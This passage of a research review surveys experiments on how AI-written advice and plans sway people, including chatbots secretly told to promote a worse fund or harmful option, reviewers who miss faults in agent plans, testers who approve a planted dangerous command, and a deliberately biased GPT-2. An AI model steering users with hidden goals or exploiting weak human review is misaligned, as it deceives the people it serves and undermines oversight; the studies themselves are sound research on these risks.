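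A plan for the clinic could do the same thing without any false statements. It could describe the weekend switch in a page that draws on the manager's own worries about staff time, and give the gradual move two lines and a remark that some teams find six months of change tiring.

The experiment separates the effect of persuasion from that of placement. It can't isolate the effects of emphasis, omission or personal appeal, because all three changed together when the model received its instruction. The models also chose their strategies as each conversation developed, so a reader already keen on a sponsored book may have prompted a more personal pitch. None of the eleven strategies covers leaving out a sponsored book's faults, which is the kind of omission that matters most in a plan.

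A much larger experiment assigned persuasion strategies at random, although it was about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models talk with 76,977 British adults, arguing for a position on one of 707 issues in each conversation. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence changed opinions 27% more than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values changed opinions less than those given the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point on a 100-point scale of agreement.

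Factual claims persuaded people even though many were wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors probably didn't add to its persuasiveness, since another model was no more persuasive when told to invent facts.

Tailoring may matter more for books because a reader's taste is a better reason to choose a novel than to support a tax. But tailoring may have done little for the books too, since that link was only a correlation.

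Hackenburg and colleagues also tested 200-word written messages with no conversation. Conversations changed opinions 41% to 52% more than these messages did, so the written text alone had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. If that holds for other decisions, a plan that the manager only reads would still influence the decision considerably, though less than a chatbot that can answer objections.

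### Two index funds, one always better

Nobody can say that a sponsored novel was the wrong choice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a decision in which one option was wrong whatever the person's tastes. Investors received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and first decided how much of it, x, to put into a stock index every period. They then chose between two funds that tracked this index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units per purchase and 3% of the final value. What investors got back for each period's money was the index's growth multiplied by:

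- Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91
- Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97

For somebody who invests 45 units a period, these come to 39.1 and 37.8, so Fund A is better. At 100 units, they come to 89.2 and 91.2, so Fund B is better. The two funds are equal at about 67 units. The index's growth is the same for both funds, so the better fund pays more in every possible market, and an investor's appetite for risk doesn't affect which fund to choose.

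Some investors had no advice. The others talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or to a human adviser, and a random draw determined which fund the adviser had to promote. The human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose that fund.

| Adviser | Investors | Correct when the adviser promoted the better fund | Correct when the adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutrally presented | 600 | 87.2% | 34.4% |
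| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 600 | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 600 | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 200 | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of 300 investors chose the better fund. The neutrally presented chatbot raised this share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. When asked 1,000 times which fund was better, without being told to promote either, the model was right 99% of the time.

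Investors most often sent one message, so many of these exchanges resembled a short written recommendation. People also had little sense that the advice was bad. On average, they rated their satisfaction with the neutrally presented chatbot at 3.75 out of 5 when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one.

Disclosing the bank's interest made no measurable difference. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, in the role of the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, but they didn't know which choice would earn it. This gave them a reason to be suspicious without telling them which recommendation to discount, so naming the fund that would earn the bonus might have worked better.

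### Chatbots compared with human advisers

The bank's chatbot was clearly more persuasive than lay people on commission, by 10 points when promoting the better fund and 14 when promoting the worse one. The comparison with professionals is less certain, because it relies on 200 people from a recruitment site who listed their job as financial adviser, and only about 100 of them promoted each fund. When the worse fund was promoted, 34.8% of investors advised by the two chatbots ended up with the better fund, compared with 38.4% of those advised by professionals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the better fund was promoted, the chatbots led by 6 points, which is only weak evidence of a real difference.

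It is also unclear why the chatbots did better than lay people. They mentioned fees more often (in 91% of conversations, compared with 80% for all the human advisers), but differences in the type of argument explained almost none of the gap. GPT-5 mini rated the chatbots' conversations as more persuasive, and these ratings accounted for much of the gap in one analysis, but they don't show what made the conversations persuasive. Investors also knew whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and may have trusted the machine more with a calculation.

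The professionals in this experiment only gave advice, so the experiment did not test whether a financial adviser would be persuaded by the chatbot's argument. The closest evidence comes from investors who had put in 67 units or more, who had higher financial literacy on average. Without advice, 88% of them chose the better fund, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues therefore question whether financial literacy is enough to protect people.

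That conclusion goes a little too far, because many of these investors, for whom Fund B was better, may have been right by luck. Among people who had put in less, for whom Fund A was better, only 28% chose it without advice and the other 72% chose Fund B. So most unaided investors picked Fund B whichever fund was better, perhaps because its 3% fee looked lower. Unlike somebody who has done the calculation, somebody who chooses that way has no answer when a chatbot points out that Fund B costs three times as much per purchase.

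The stakes were also tiny. With the experiment's average returns, choosing the wrong fund cost about 4 pence for somebody who invested 45 units a period and 6 pence for somebody who invested 100, so people had little reason to check the advice. The same choice would cost between 2% and 3% of a real pension, or £2,000 to £3,000 on £100,000. More people would presumably check the advice then, but higher stakes would help less if people didn't know what to calculate.

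### Hidden goals in other decisions

Two other experiments gave models a hidden goal and measured how people's preferences changed. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to imagine buying things such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with personal problems such as a quarrel with a friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated all four, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. In the purchases, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with a neutral assistant and 61.4% with one secretly promoting a harmful option. In the personal problems, the figures were 12.8% and 42.3%.

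These shifts of about 30 points are close to those for the books and the funds, but they are harder to interpret. The choices were hypothetical, and moving from one harmful option to another also counted as a switch. For the personal problems, the researchers themselves had to decide which way of coping was best.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran much larger experiments at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as getting people to put more of an imaginary sum into a risky fund. One version received instructions to use manipulative tactics. The other received only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that argued for the same side. The table shows how many of the people who started out on the other side changed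 their minds:

| Decision | One-sided cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable or risky fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Two health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the fund decision, conversation steered people far more than the cards did. In the health decision, the model without manipulative tactics did no better than the cards, which were a few written reviews. People found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, and the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they were presented as other users' experiences. The same model's effect therefore depends a lot on the subject. The cards were also one-sided, so the full effect of the conversations compared with neutral information is unknown.

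People's behaviour changed less than their stated preferences. In the finance experiments, 60% to 62% of people who had talked to the model were willing to invest a small bonus in the strategy they ended up with, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. For the supplements, about 10% gave up part of their bonus to try one, whether or not they had used the chatbot.

Manipulative tactics clearly helped with the supplements, but in most other comparisons they added little or nothing. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, a third version of the assistant was given a list of tactics such as flattery and false urgency, but it was no more successful than the version with only a hidden goal. In the public-policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues analysed, the model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies, compared with 9% for the other version, but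 it was not reliably more persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. A reviewer who checks a plan only for scare tactics and false deadlines could therefore miss much of the steering.

### Taste, fact and the difficulty of checking

People should be easier to steer on matters of taste than on matters of fact. A reader may have no settled ranking of five novels that all match the request, so a small push can decide which one they choose. They also can't check a model's claim that they will love a book without reading it, whereas a correct calculation can be enough to refute a false factual claim, however cleverly the model argues for it.

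Yet the funds moved about as much as the books. Suppose that a share f of investors choose whatever the adviser promotes, and that the rest are right with probability q. The share who choose correctly is then

- f + (1 − f) × q when the adviser promotes the better fund
- (1 − f) × q when the adviser promotes the worse one.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves f. For the neutrally presented chatbot, f is 87.2 − 34.4, or about 53%, and the investors who didn't follow it were right 73% of the time. For human advisers, f is 31% if they are lay people and 44% if they are professionals. The same reasoning gives 47% for the books, assuming that people who didn't follow the persuasive chatbot chose as they would have with the neutral one. This is a rough model, since some people may follow good advice more readily than bad, but it gives no evidence that investors were harder to steer because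 their question had a right answer.

The likely reason is that a fact protects people only if they check it. Comparing the funds takes two subtractions and two multiplications, but investors had to work out for themselves which ones to do. To anyone who didn't, the choice between a low charge per purchase and a low final fee looked like a matter of taste. An adviser could argue for either fund with a true statement, because Fund B cost three times as much per purchase and Fund A took three times as large a share at the end. Unaided investors did better when one fund's advantage was larger, as we would expect if part of the problem was that the funds were hard to tell apart.

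The clinic manager's decision involves both judgement and fact. How much disruption to accept for 400 hours of staff time is largely a matter of judgement, and a model told to favour the weekend switch could push the manager towards it, as the chatbots pushed people towards certain books. Whether laboratory results went missing at other clinics is a question of fact, but a manager who doesn't think to ask about them is in a worse position than the investors, who had all the numbers in front of them.

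## Do people correct a faulty multi-step plan before it is carried out?

People usually don't correct a faulty plan before it is carried out, at least in the few experiments that have tested this. Readers have more chances to object to a plan than to a single recommendation, because they can change one step and keep the rest. But they also have more to check, and a finished draft acts as a default. Most of the evidence concerns AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them carry out plans as well as write them. Approving an agent's plan may be a person's last chance to stop a mistake.

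### Six everyday plans, three of them faulty

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people an assistant based on GPT-3.5 that handled six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. For each task, the assistant wrote a numbered plan with up to three levels of steps (such as 2, 2.1 and 2.1.1). It then turned each top-level step into a single action, a rule that people learned in a tutorial.

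About half the people could edit the plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. The researchers also varied who supervised the execution. Supervisors could approve each action, comment on it or replace it, while everyone else had to accept whatever the agent did. These two variations produced four groups of 60 to 64 people.

Three of the plans had a fault. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions under step 2, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The remedy was to split the step. In the television task, the plan ended with a step to notify the user, but the agent had no action for this. In the run shown in the paper, the agent booked the same repair twice.

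The table shows how many people in the group that could neither edit nor supervise trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. It also compares that group's success with that of people who could do both.

| Task | Fault in the plan | Trusted the plan | Success with no control | Success with editing and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step | 89% | 0% | 13% |
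| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Television repair | Unusable final step | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Alarm | None | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | None | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% | 22% |

On average, 86% of this group trusted the faulty plans and 87% trusted the correct ones, so their trust was almost no guide to whether a plan was sound. The faulty plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, which should, if anything, have made readers warier.

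He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a correct plan or distrusted a faulty one. All four groups scored about 50%, the same as if they had trusted every plan. That measure is harsh for the credit card plan, which 79% of people trusted and which worked 78% of the time. The currency plan is a clearer failure. It never worked unedited, and only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit it ended up with both transactions, so the fault got through close to 90% of the time.

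The 90% figure, however, probably overstates how often people miss ordinary mistakes, because this fault depended on a quirk of the software. A human assistant with the same plan would have made both trades, and a reader who had forgotten one rule from the tutorial could not have found the problem by thinking about currency.

Editing also damaged good plans. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, and they deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them. Quality scores fell for all three correct plans, and success on the alarm task dropped from about 92% without editing to 78% with it. If editing always fixed 12% of faulty plans and ruined 14% of good ones, it would raise overall success only when more than half of all plans were faulty. Those two rates are the best and worst results from six tasks, so the break-even point could be quite different, but they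 illustrate why letting people edit plans isn't automatically a safeguard.

Supervising the agent as it carried out the plan helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan for that trip was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate was 3% to 6% without supervision and 22% or 23% with it, so most people who supervised still ended up with the wrong trip. People who edited plans were less confident in them but no better at judging them.

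### Plans that a reader can check completely

People do better when they are given all the information they need. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study with 30 participants, used a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. Some plans came from Fast Downward, a classical planning program that searches possible sequences of moves, and these were always right. Others came from GPT-4o, and the researchers arranged for half of those to be wrong.

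People correctly accepted or rejected 76% of GPT-4o's plans, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and 88% of the classical planner's. The difference could be due to chance. It would also arise if people leaned towards accepting plans, because the classical planner is never wrong and accepting its plans is always correct. People trusted the classical planner much more, rating it 5.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.0 for GPT-4o, even before they learned whether the plan they were judging was correct. But by the time they rated the second plan from each planner, they had already seen the outcome of an earlier plan, so some of that trust came from experience.

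Explanations raised people's accuracy in judging GPT-4o's plans from 76% to 88% but barely changed their trust. The gain in accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and each one stated whether the plan was right and, if not, what was wrong with it. Only the people given explanations saw the answer before deciding, so their higher accuracy is unsurprising. It is also unsurprising that trust barely changed, since an accurate explanation of why half the plans fail gives people no reason to trust the planner more.

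In another version, people chose a line in the plan, and GPT-4o rewrote the plan from there. Trust rose a little and accuracy fell to 69%, though neither change was statistically reliable. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected. If so, a manager who asks a model to "improve" a plan could check the second version less carefully than the first.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks, together with the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. People gave accurate feedback less often on the faulty plans, but this comparison is shaky because a statistical model in the same paper shows the opposite pattern. People may miss a plan's faults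 partly because they pay more attention to the draft. In separate interviews with 12 people, five concentrated on the draft first, and three more used the plan only for reference.

### Why a wrong early step can look sound

Suppose the clinic manager has chosen the weekend switch, and the model proposes this plan:

1. On Friday at 6 p.m., export all patient records and completed test results from the old system.
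2. Load the exported file into the new system.
3. Confirm that the number of records loaded equals the number exported.
4. Have two doctors compare 50 records in the new system with the exported file.
5. Shut down the old system, including its link to the laboratory.

Step 1 is wrong because its export leaves out tests that the clinic has ordered but the laboratory hasn't finished. On Monday the laboratory sends 60 results, and the new system has no orders to match them to. Steps 2 to 5 are reasonable if the export is complete, and they make the plan look careful.

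The two checks can't find the fault, because both compare the new system with the exported file. In general, passing a check changes the odds that the export is complete like this:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(pass if complete) / P(pass if incomplete).

If the checks pass 95% of the time in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the manager has learned nothing about step 1. The manager would learn more from a check against the laboratory's own list of unfinished tests, because an incomplete export would nearly always fail it.

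People who watch agents at work make a related mistake. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants usually looked at the final result first and then went through the steps from the beginning. Because the agent had carried on after its first error, they expected it to correct itself later and overlooked where the error began. The clinic's final result would also look right on Sunday night, with every record in place and 50 of them checked by doctors.

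How a plan divides the work also affects what people check. If "transfer the list of unfinished tests" had its own line, the manager could ask who would do it and how. If the plan compressed steps 1 to 4 into "migrate and verify the records", the manager would not even see the doctors' comparison. But dividing the work into more steps makes the list longer and more tiring to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors in a wordy display of an agent's steps.

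A numbered list also shows the order of the steps but not which steps depend on others. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared an ordinary chat record with a workflow view of what an agent had done. People recalled 94% of the main steps after seeing the workflow, compared with 78% after seeing the chat. In one task, the agent had read a list of existing reviews but never used it to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. This was hard to notice in the finished spreadsheet, but the workflow view showed that the connection between the steps was missing. The currency plan similarly listed both transactions, and the fault was in how the first led to the second.

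### Approval rates in everyday use

Engineers at the software company Atlassian approved 433 of 527 coding plans written by an AI agent, or 82%, according to *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (2024). Engineers could give feedback along the way, so 82% isn't the share they accepted unchanged. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports that the agent wrote code for 87% of the approved plans, that 25% got as far as a formal proposal to change the company's software, and that engineers accepted 59% of those proposals. On these figures, only about 55 to 65 of the 433 approved plans led to code that the company kept. Some of the others may have been good plans that the agent carried out badly.

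Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of plans. They may read plans more closely than permission requests, or plans may be wrong more often or offer more to disagree with. A user who rejects a plan may also only want a different approach, and could still have missed an error elsewhere in the plan.

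A high approval rate doesn't show that people review badly, because most proposals may be fine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous. A careful reviewer blocks all 20 plus 10 harmless ones, while a careless reviewer blocks 30 at random and, on average, catches fewer than one of the dangerous ones. Both approve 97%. Users can also keep the share of bad proposals low by choosing what to delegate. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) usually gave agents only small, well-bounded tasks when working on software that a business relied on.

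To tell the two reviewers apart, researchers need to compare how often the same people approve proposals known to be bad and proposals known to be good. He and colleagues made a similar comparison in their experiment, with results of 86% and 87%, but they measured trust instead of approval. Anthropic ran half of such a test on permission requests. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

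The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automatic check. The drop over a session may also partly reflect which testers remained, since people who click quickly get through more requests. But a clearly dangerous command should be easier to catch than a plausible mistake in a plan, so 13.6% is discouraging even if developers do several times better on their own projects.

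Developers who review agents' code carefully may still approve agents' actions without a close look. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven kinds. Developers were less likely to give agents a lot of freedom in planning than in any other activity, which fits the high rejection rate for plans. The results are self-reported, and the sample wasn't representative.

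Fatigue and missing information in the requests explain some of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, people had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A plan can also leave out the effects of an action. If it says "Shut down the old system, including its link to the laboratory", the manager has to work out that Monday's results will then have nowhere to go.

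## Are experts less affected by how options are presented?

Presentation usually affects experts about as much as other people, judging by the few studies that tested both groups. The ratio of the effect on experts to the effect on others ranges from about 0.7, for mechanics who saw an incomplete fault tree, to more than 1. The evidence comes from doctors, judges, estate agents and officials who worked without AI. Nearly all of it concerns a single choice or number, so it is a better guide to how experts read one line of a plan than to how they review the whole plan.

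### Surgery or radiation

Barbara McNeil and colleagues ran the best-known comparison in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). They asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Surgery had better long-term results but killed some patients early on:

| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
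|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

In one study, some people read how many patients would live and others read how many would die. Among the doctors, 84% chose surgery after reading the survival figures and 50% after reading the mortality figures, a shift of 34 points, according to Statistics.com's *Puzzle*. Tversky, who worked on the study, later reported with Kahneman that the shift across all three groups, including the doctors, was 26 points. The doctors' shift was therefore more than 1.3 times that of the other participants.

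Prospect theory can explain why the preference changes. On the curve from the disease problem, where a number x feels like x^0.88, radiation's early advantage of 10 patients is worth 7.6 as deaths avoided (0 against 10) but only 5.1 as extra survivors (100 against 90). Surgery's five-year advantage of 12 patients is worth 6.3 as deaths avoided (66 against 78) and 7.1 as extra survivors (34 against 22). The early advantage therefore looks bigger when the results are given as deaths, and the late advantage looks bigger when they are given as survivors. This calculation leaves out the one-year figures, which favour radiation either way. It doesn't depend on medical knowledge, which may be why having that knowledge didn't help.

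Doctors read survival curves differently from patients. In one comparison, 51% of health professionals said that points between the two ends of the curves had influenced them most, compared with 11% of patients. Doctors' opinions of a patient can also change how much framing affects them. In the dissertation *Human decision-making in medicine*, physicians showed a typical framing effect when they chose a treatment for people with haemophilia, but none when the patients were intravenous drug users. Strong prior views may reduce the effect of wording, though in this case they were hardly a better basis for the decision.

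Statistical skill doesn't make doctors much less susceptible to framing either. *What do we know about communicating risk?* (Moore, Derry and colleagues, 2008) cites a test of three simple number questions on which 71% of patients at an American clinic got at most one right, compared with 5% of medical students. But the review also found that hospital doctors, general practitioners, pharmacists and the people who buy health services are influenced much more by results presented as relative risk reductions than as absolute differences or numbers needed to treat. Verbal descriptions of risk also varied widely. When graduate students and health professionals in Singapore had to label a risk of 1 in 20, their answers ranged from "rare" to "very common".

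### Officials, managers and a real report to doctors

Officials often choose among options that somebody else has written up, so they are the closest match to the reader of a plan. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports four experiments with 1,337 Norwegian professionals. Financial advisers chose between pension investments, and leaders in a municipality and a hospital chose between ways of handling layoffs. The fourth group, a mix of employees and leaders, considered a salary negotiation. Some participants decided for themselves and others for a client or colleague.

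People in all four experiments leaned more towards the risky option when the text described losses, and deciding for somebody else made no consistent difference. The effect was small, with the average preference rising by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. That is less than 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 for the disease problem in the Many Labs project. Showing everyone both versions may have reduced the effect, because people could notice the repetition and answer consistently. A Bayesian check in the same paper found the evidence for and against a framing effect close to evenly balanced in each experiment.

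Other studies of officials found clearer effects. In 2014, Valerie Reyna and colleagues reported larger framing effects among intelligence agents than among college students. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this difference because it proposes that people rely more on gist as they gain experience. Mayiwar also cites studies in which framing influenced public managers.

All of these decisions were hypothetical, but a trial in Ontario nursing homes tested framing in a report that doctors received about their own prescribing. One version counted the residents at risk from certain drugs, with red graphs, and the other counted those safe from that risk, with green graphs. McCleary, Desveaux and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement is a necessary condition to test audit and feedback design features*, found no difference in prescribing between the two versions after six months among 267 doctors.

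The most likely reason is that few doctors read the report, as only 29% downloaded the first one. The results are compatible with the risk version lowering prescriptions by up to 0.07 drugs per resident. If only the doctors who read the report responded, that would be a reduction of about 0.25 drugs for each of their residents, a fifth of the average. So the trial doesn't rule out a sizeable effect on doctors who open the report. In interviews, some doctors who had received the "safe" version found it harder to interpret, partly because other reports counted residents at risk.

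### Pre-filled numbers in prescribing software

The strongest field evidence comes from studies of prescribing software, because the doctors are treating real patients and can change a pre-filled number in seconds. In *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021) randomised 36 clinics and emergency departments in the Bronx, with 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients. Half kept their existing settings for new opioid prescriptions, usually 30 tablets or a blank field, and the other half got a default of 10 tablets.

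The new default raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points. The reported fall of 2.1 tablets in the average prescription is less certain because it depends on the statistical model. Before adjustment, the average fell by 6.9 tablets at the sites with the new default and by 10.4 at the others. Doctors also didn't simply accept the default, since the median prescription before the trial was 15 tablets although the default was often 30.

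Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues randomly set the default number of opioid tablets at two Californian emergency departments to 5, 10, 15 or blank every four weeks, as NEJM Journal Watch describes. Clinicians prescribed 0.19 more tablets for each extra tablet in the default, according to MDedge's *Default EMR settings can influence opioid prescribing*. HCPLive reports that a default of 5 led to 1.8 fewer tablets than a default of 15. We would see this pattern if clinicians accepted the pre-filled number in about a fifth of prescriptions and ignored it in the rest.

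*Association between electronic medical record implementation of default opioid prescription quantities*, a before-and-after study, found a similar fraction. When two emergency departments replaced a blank field with a default of 10, the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%. The share for 11 to 19 tablets fell by 13 percentage points and the share for 20 fell by 7, so much of the change came from doctors who would otherwise have chosen a nearby number.

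Doctors follow a default much more often when they have little reason to prefer the alternative. In 2016 Mitesh Patel and colleagues reported that the share of generic prescriptions rose from 75% to 98% after software began prescribing the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box.

One study allows a comparison by seniority. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, examined a Memphis emergency department that replaced a default of 20 tablets with a blank field:

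| Prescribers | Emergency medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors (attendings) | −4.9 tablets | −5.3 tablets |
| Doctors in training (residents) | −5.1 tablets | −0.3 tablets |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | −6.3 tablets | −0.2 tablets |

In emergency medicine, the expert ratio of senior doctors to residents was 0.95. In surgery the ratio means little because the residents barely changed their prescribing, but the senior doctors clearly responded more. Lord and colleagues suspect that the surgical residents had become used to prescribing 20. If so, removing a default may not undo the habit it created. The study had no control group, and attention to opioid prescribing was growing at the time, so some of the fall may have had other causes.

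### Loaded dice and listing prices

An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards it. In an experiment described in *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time, along with a prosecutor's demand for three or nine months on probation. They gave longer sentences after the higher demand, even though the instructions said the number was random. The well-known story that German judges rolled dice before passing sentence differs a little from the real experiments.

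In another experiment from *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), junior lawyers rolled dice that were loaded to produce a three or a nine. They wrote the result down themselves as the prosecutor's demand, and 79% called it irrelevant to their decision. Yet their sentences averaged about five months after a three and eight months after a nine. Across this research group's studies, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers but more certain of their judgements.

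Anchoring effects are easiest to compare using an anchoring index, which divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe trial judges who read a demand for a sentence of either 12 or 34 months from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. The judges' sentences differed by almost eight months between the two demands, an index of about 36%.

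In a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, estate agents and students toured a house and estimated its value after seeing one of several listing prices. Kahneman later reported that the gap between the agents' estimates was 41% of the gap between the listing prices, compared with 48% for the students. The students admitted that the listing price had influenced them, but the agents denied it, so experts' denials of such influence are weak evidence that it didn't happen.

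Later research supports much of this. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports an anchoring index of 67% for estate agents. In other experiments, American judges awarded different damages after hearing about an award on a television court show. A preregistered experiment with 475 German law students found that both the prosecution's and the defence's recommendations influenced sentences, but their order made no difference. That counts against Englich's suggestion that defendants would benefit if the defence spoke first. The experiment tested lawyers' recommendations, which carry some information, so it doesn't confirm that random numbers have the same effect.

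The effect may also be much smaller in a real market. In an analysis of more than 14,000 home sales, overpricing an average home by 10% to 20% raised its sale price by only $117 to $163. Unlike participants in an experiment, who have to give a number, buyers and sellers can compare other houses and walk away.

### When experience helps

Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein argued in 2009 that experience produces reliable intuition when a task follows regular patterns and people get prompt, clear feedback. Judges rarely get such feedback on whether a sentence was right. Doctors who prescribe painkillers usually find out only when they prescribed too few tablets, because patients who run out may come back, while those with tablets left over usually don't. Doctors in the Bronx didn't become less responsive to the new default as they got used to it. Its effect on the share of small prescriptions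 was 2 percentage points larger after the first six months than during them.

Experience does help people notice a number that makes no sense. In negotiation experiments, a precise opening offer, such as €121.63, influences amateurs more than a round one. Too much precision can make an offer less influential with experts, presumably because they know nobody can value the item to the cent.

Knowing the base rate should help in the same way, because a doctor can use it to work out the absolute risk reduction from the relative one. But the professionals in the studies that Moore and colleagues reviewed still responded more to relative figures, so knowing the base rate doesn't mean a doctor will use it.

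A hospital administrator reviewing the clinic's plan would have both kinds of task. Staff costs come up every month, and a wrong estimate soon appears in the accounts, so the administrator should notice an odd figure for the 400 hours. A change of records software may come up only a few times in a career, and the administrator may never hear how other clinics fared, so seniority is probably a poor safeguard for that decision.

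### Is the expert following a colleague's advice?

Some of this responsiveness may be sensible. Bachhuber and colleagues chose 10 tablets because, based on their clinical judgement and the literature, that was enough for three to five days. A busy doctor who accepted that number was in effect taking reasonable advice from colleagues. A listing price is also informative, since better houses usually cost more.

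This can't be the whole explanation, because people also respond to numbers that carry no information. The junior lawyers had rolled dice to get theirs. In another of the German experiments, a spectator shouting "Set him free!" or calling for five years in jail influenced the sentence. The Californian defaults changed at random, although the clinicians may not have known that.

Experts who treat a default as advice can be wrong about where it came from. The Memphis hospital had introduced its 20-tablet default to speed up prescribing, not because 20 was the right amount, so doctors who took it for a clinical recommendation were mistaken. An administrator could make the same mistake with a language model's plan by assuming that the first option or the suggested date reflects somebody's experience of similar projects.

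## How often do experts catch errors and omissions in AI-written recommendations?

Experts often miss errors in AI-written advice. In studies where researchers knew which advice was wrong, experts missed between about a sixth and about four-fifths of it. They tended to miss less when they could check a statement against something in front of them, and the layout of the text may also matter. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, but most studies of experts reviewing AI advice come from medicine. Most of these studies concern wrong statements rather than omissions, which can do just as much harm.

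### An instruction or a description

The wording of a one-line recommendation can affect whether experts follow it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or the police, and the researchers told them to choose the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each call summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

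One group decided without advice. The others saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers had trained a biased version to recommend the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, which took only 2,000 short example sentences. Some participants read the advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") and others as a description ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). Under the hotline's rules, the two meant almost the same thing. The table shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the model recommended it or flagged the call:

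| Advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased model, instruction | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Biased model, instruction | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Unbiased model, description | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Biased model, description | 0.87 | 0.99 |

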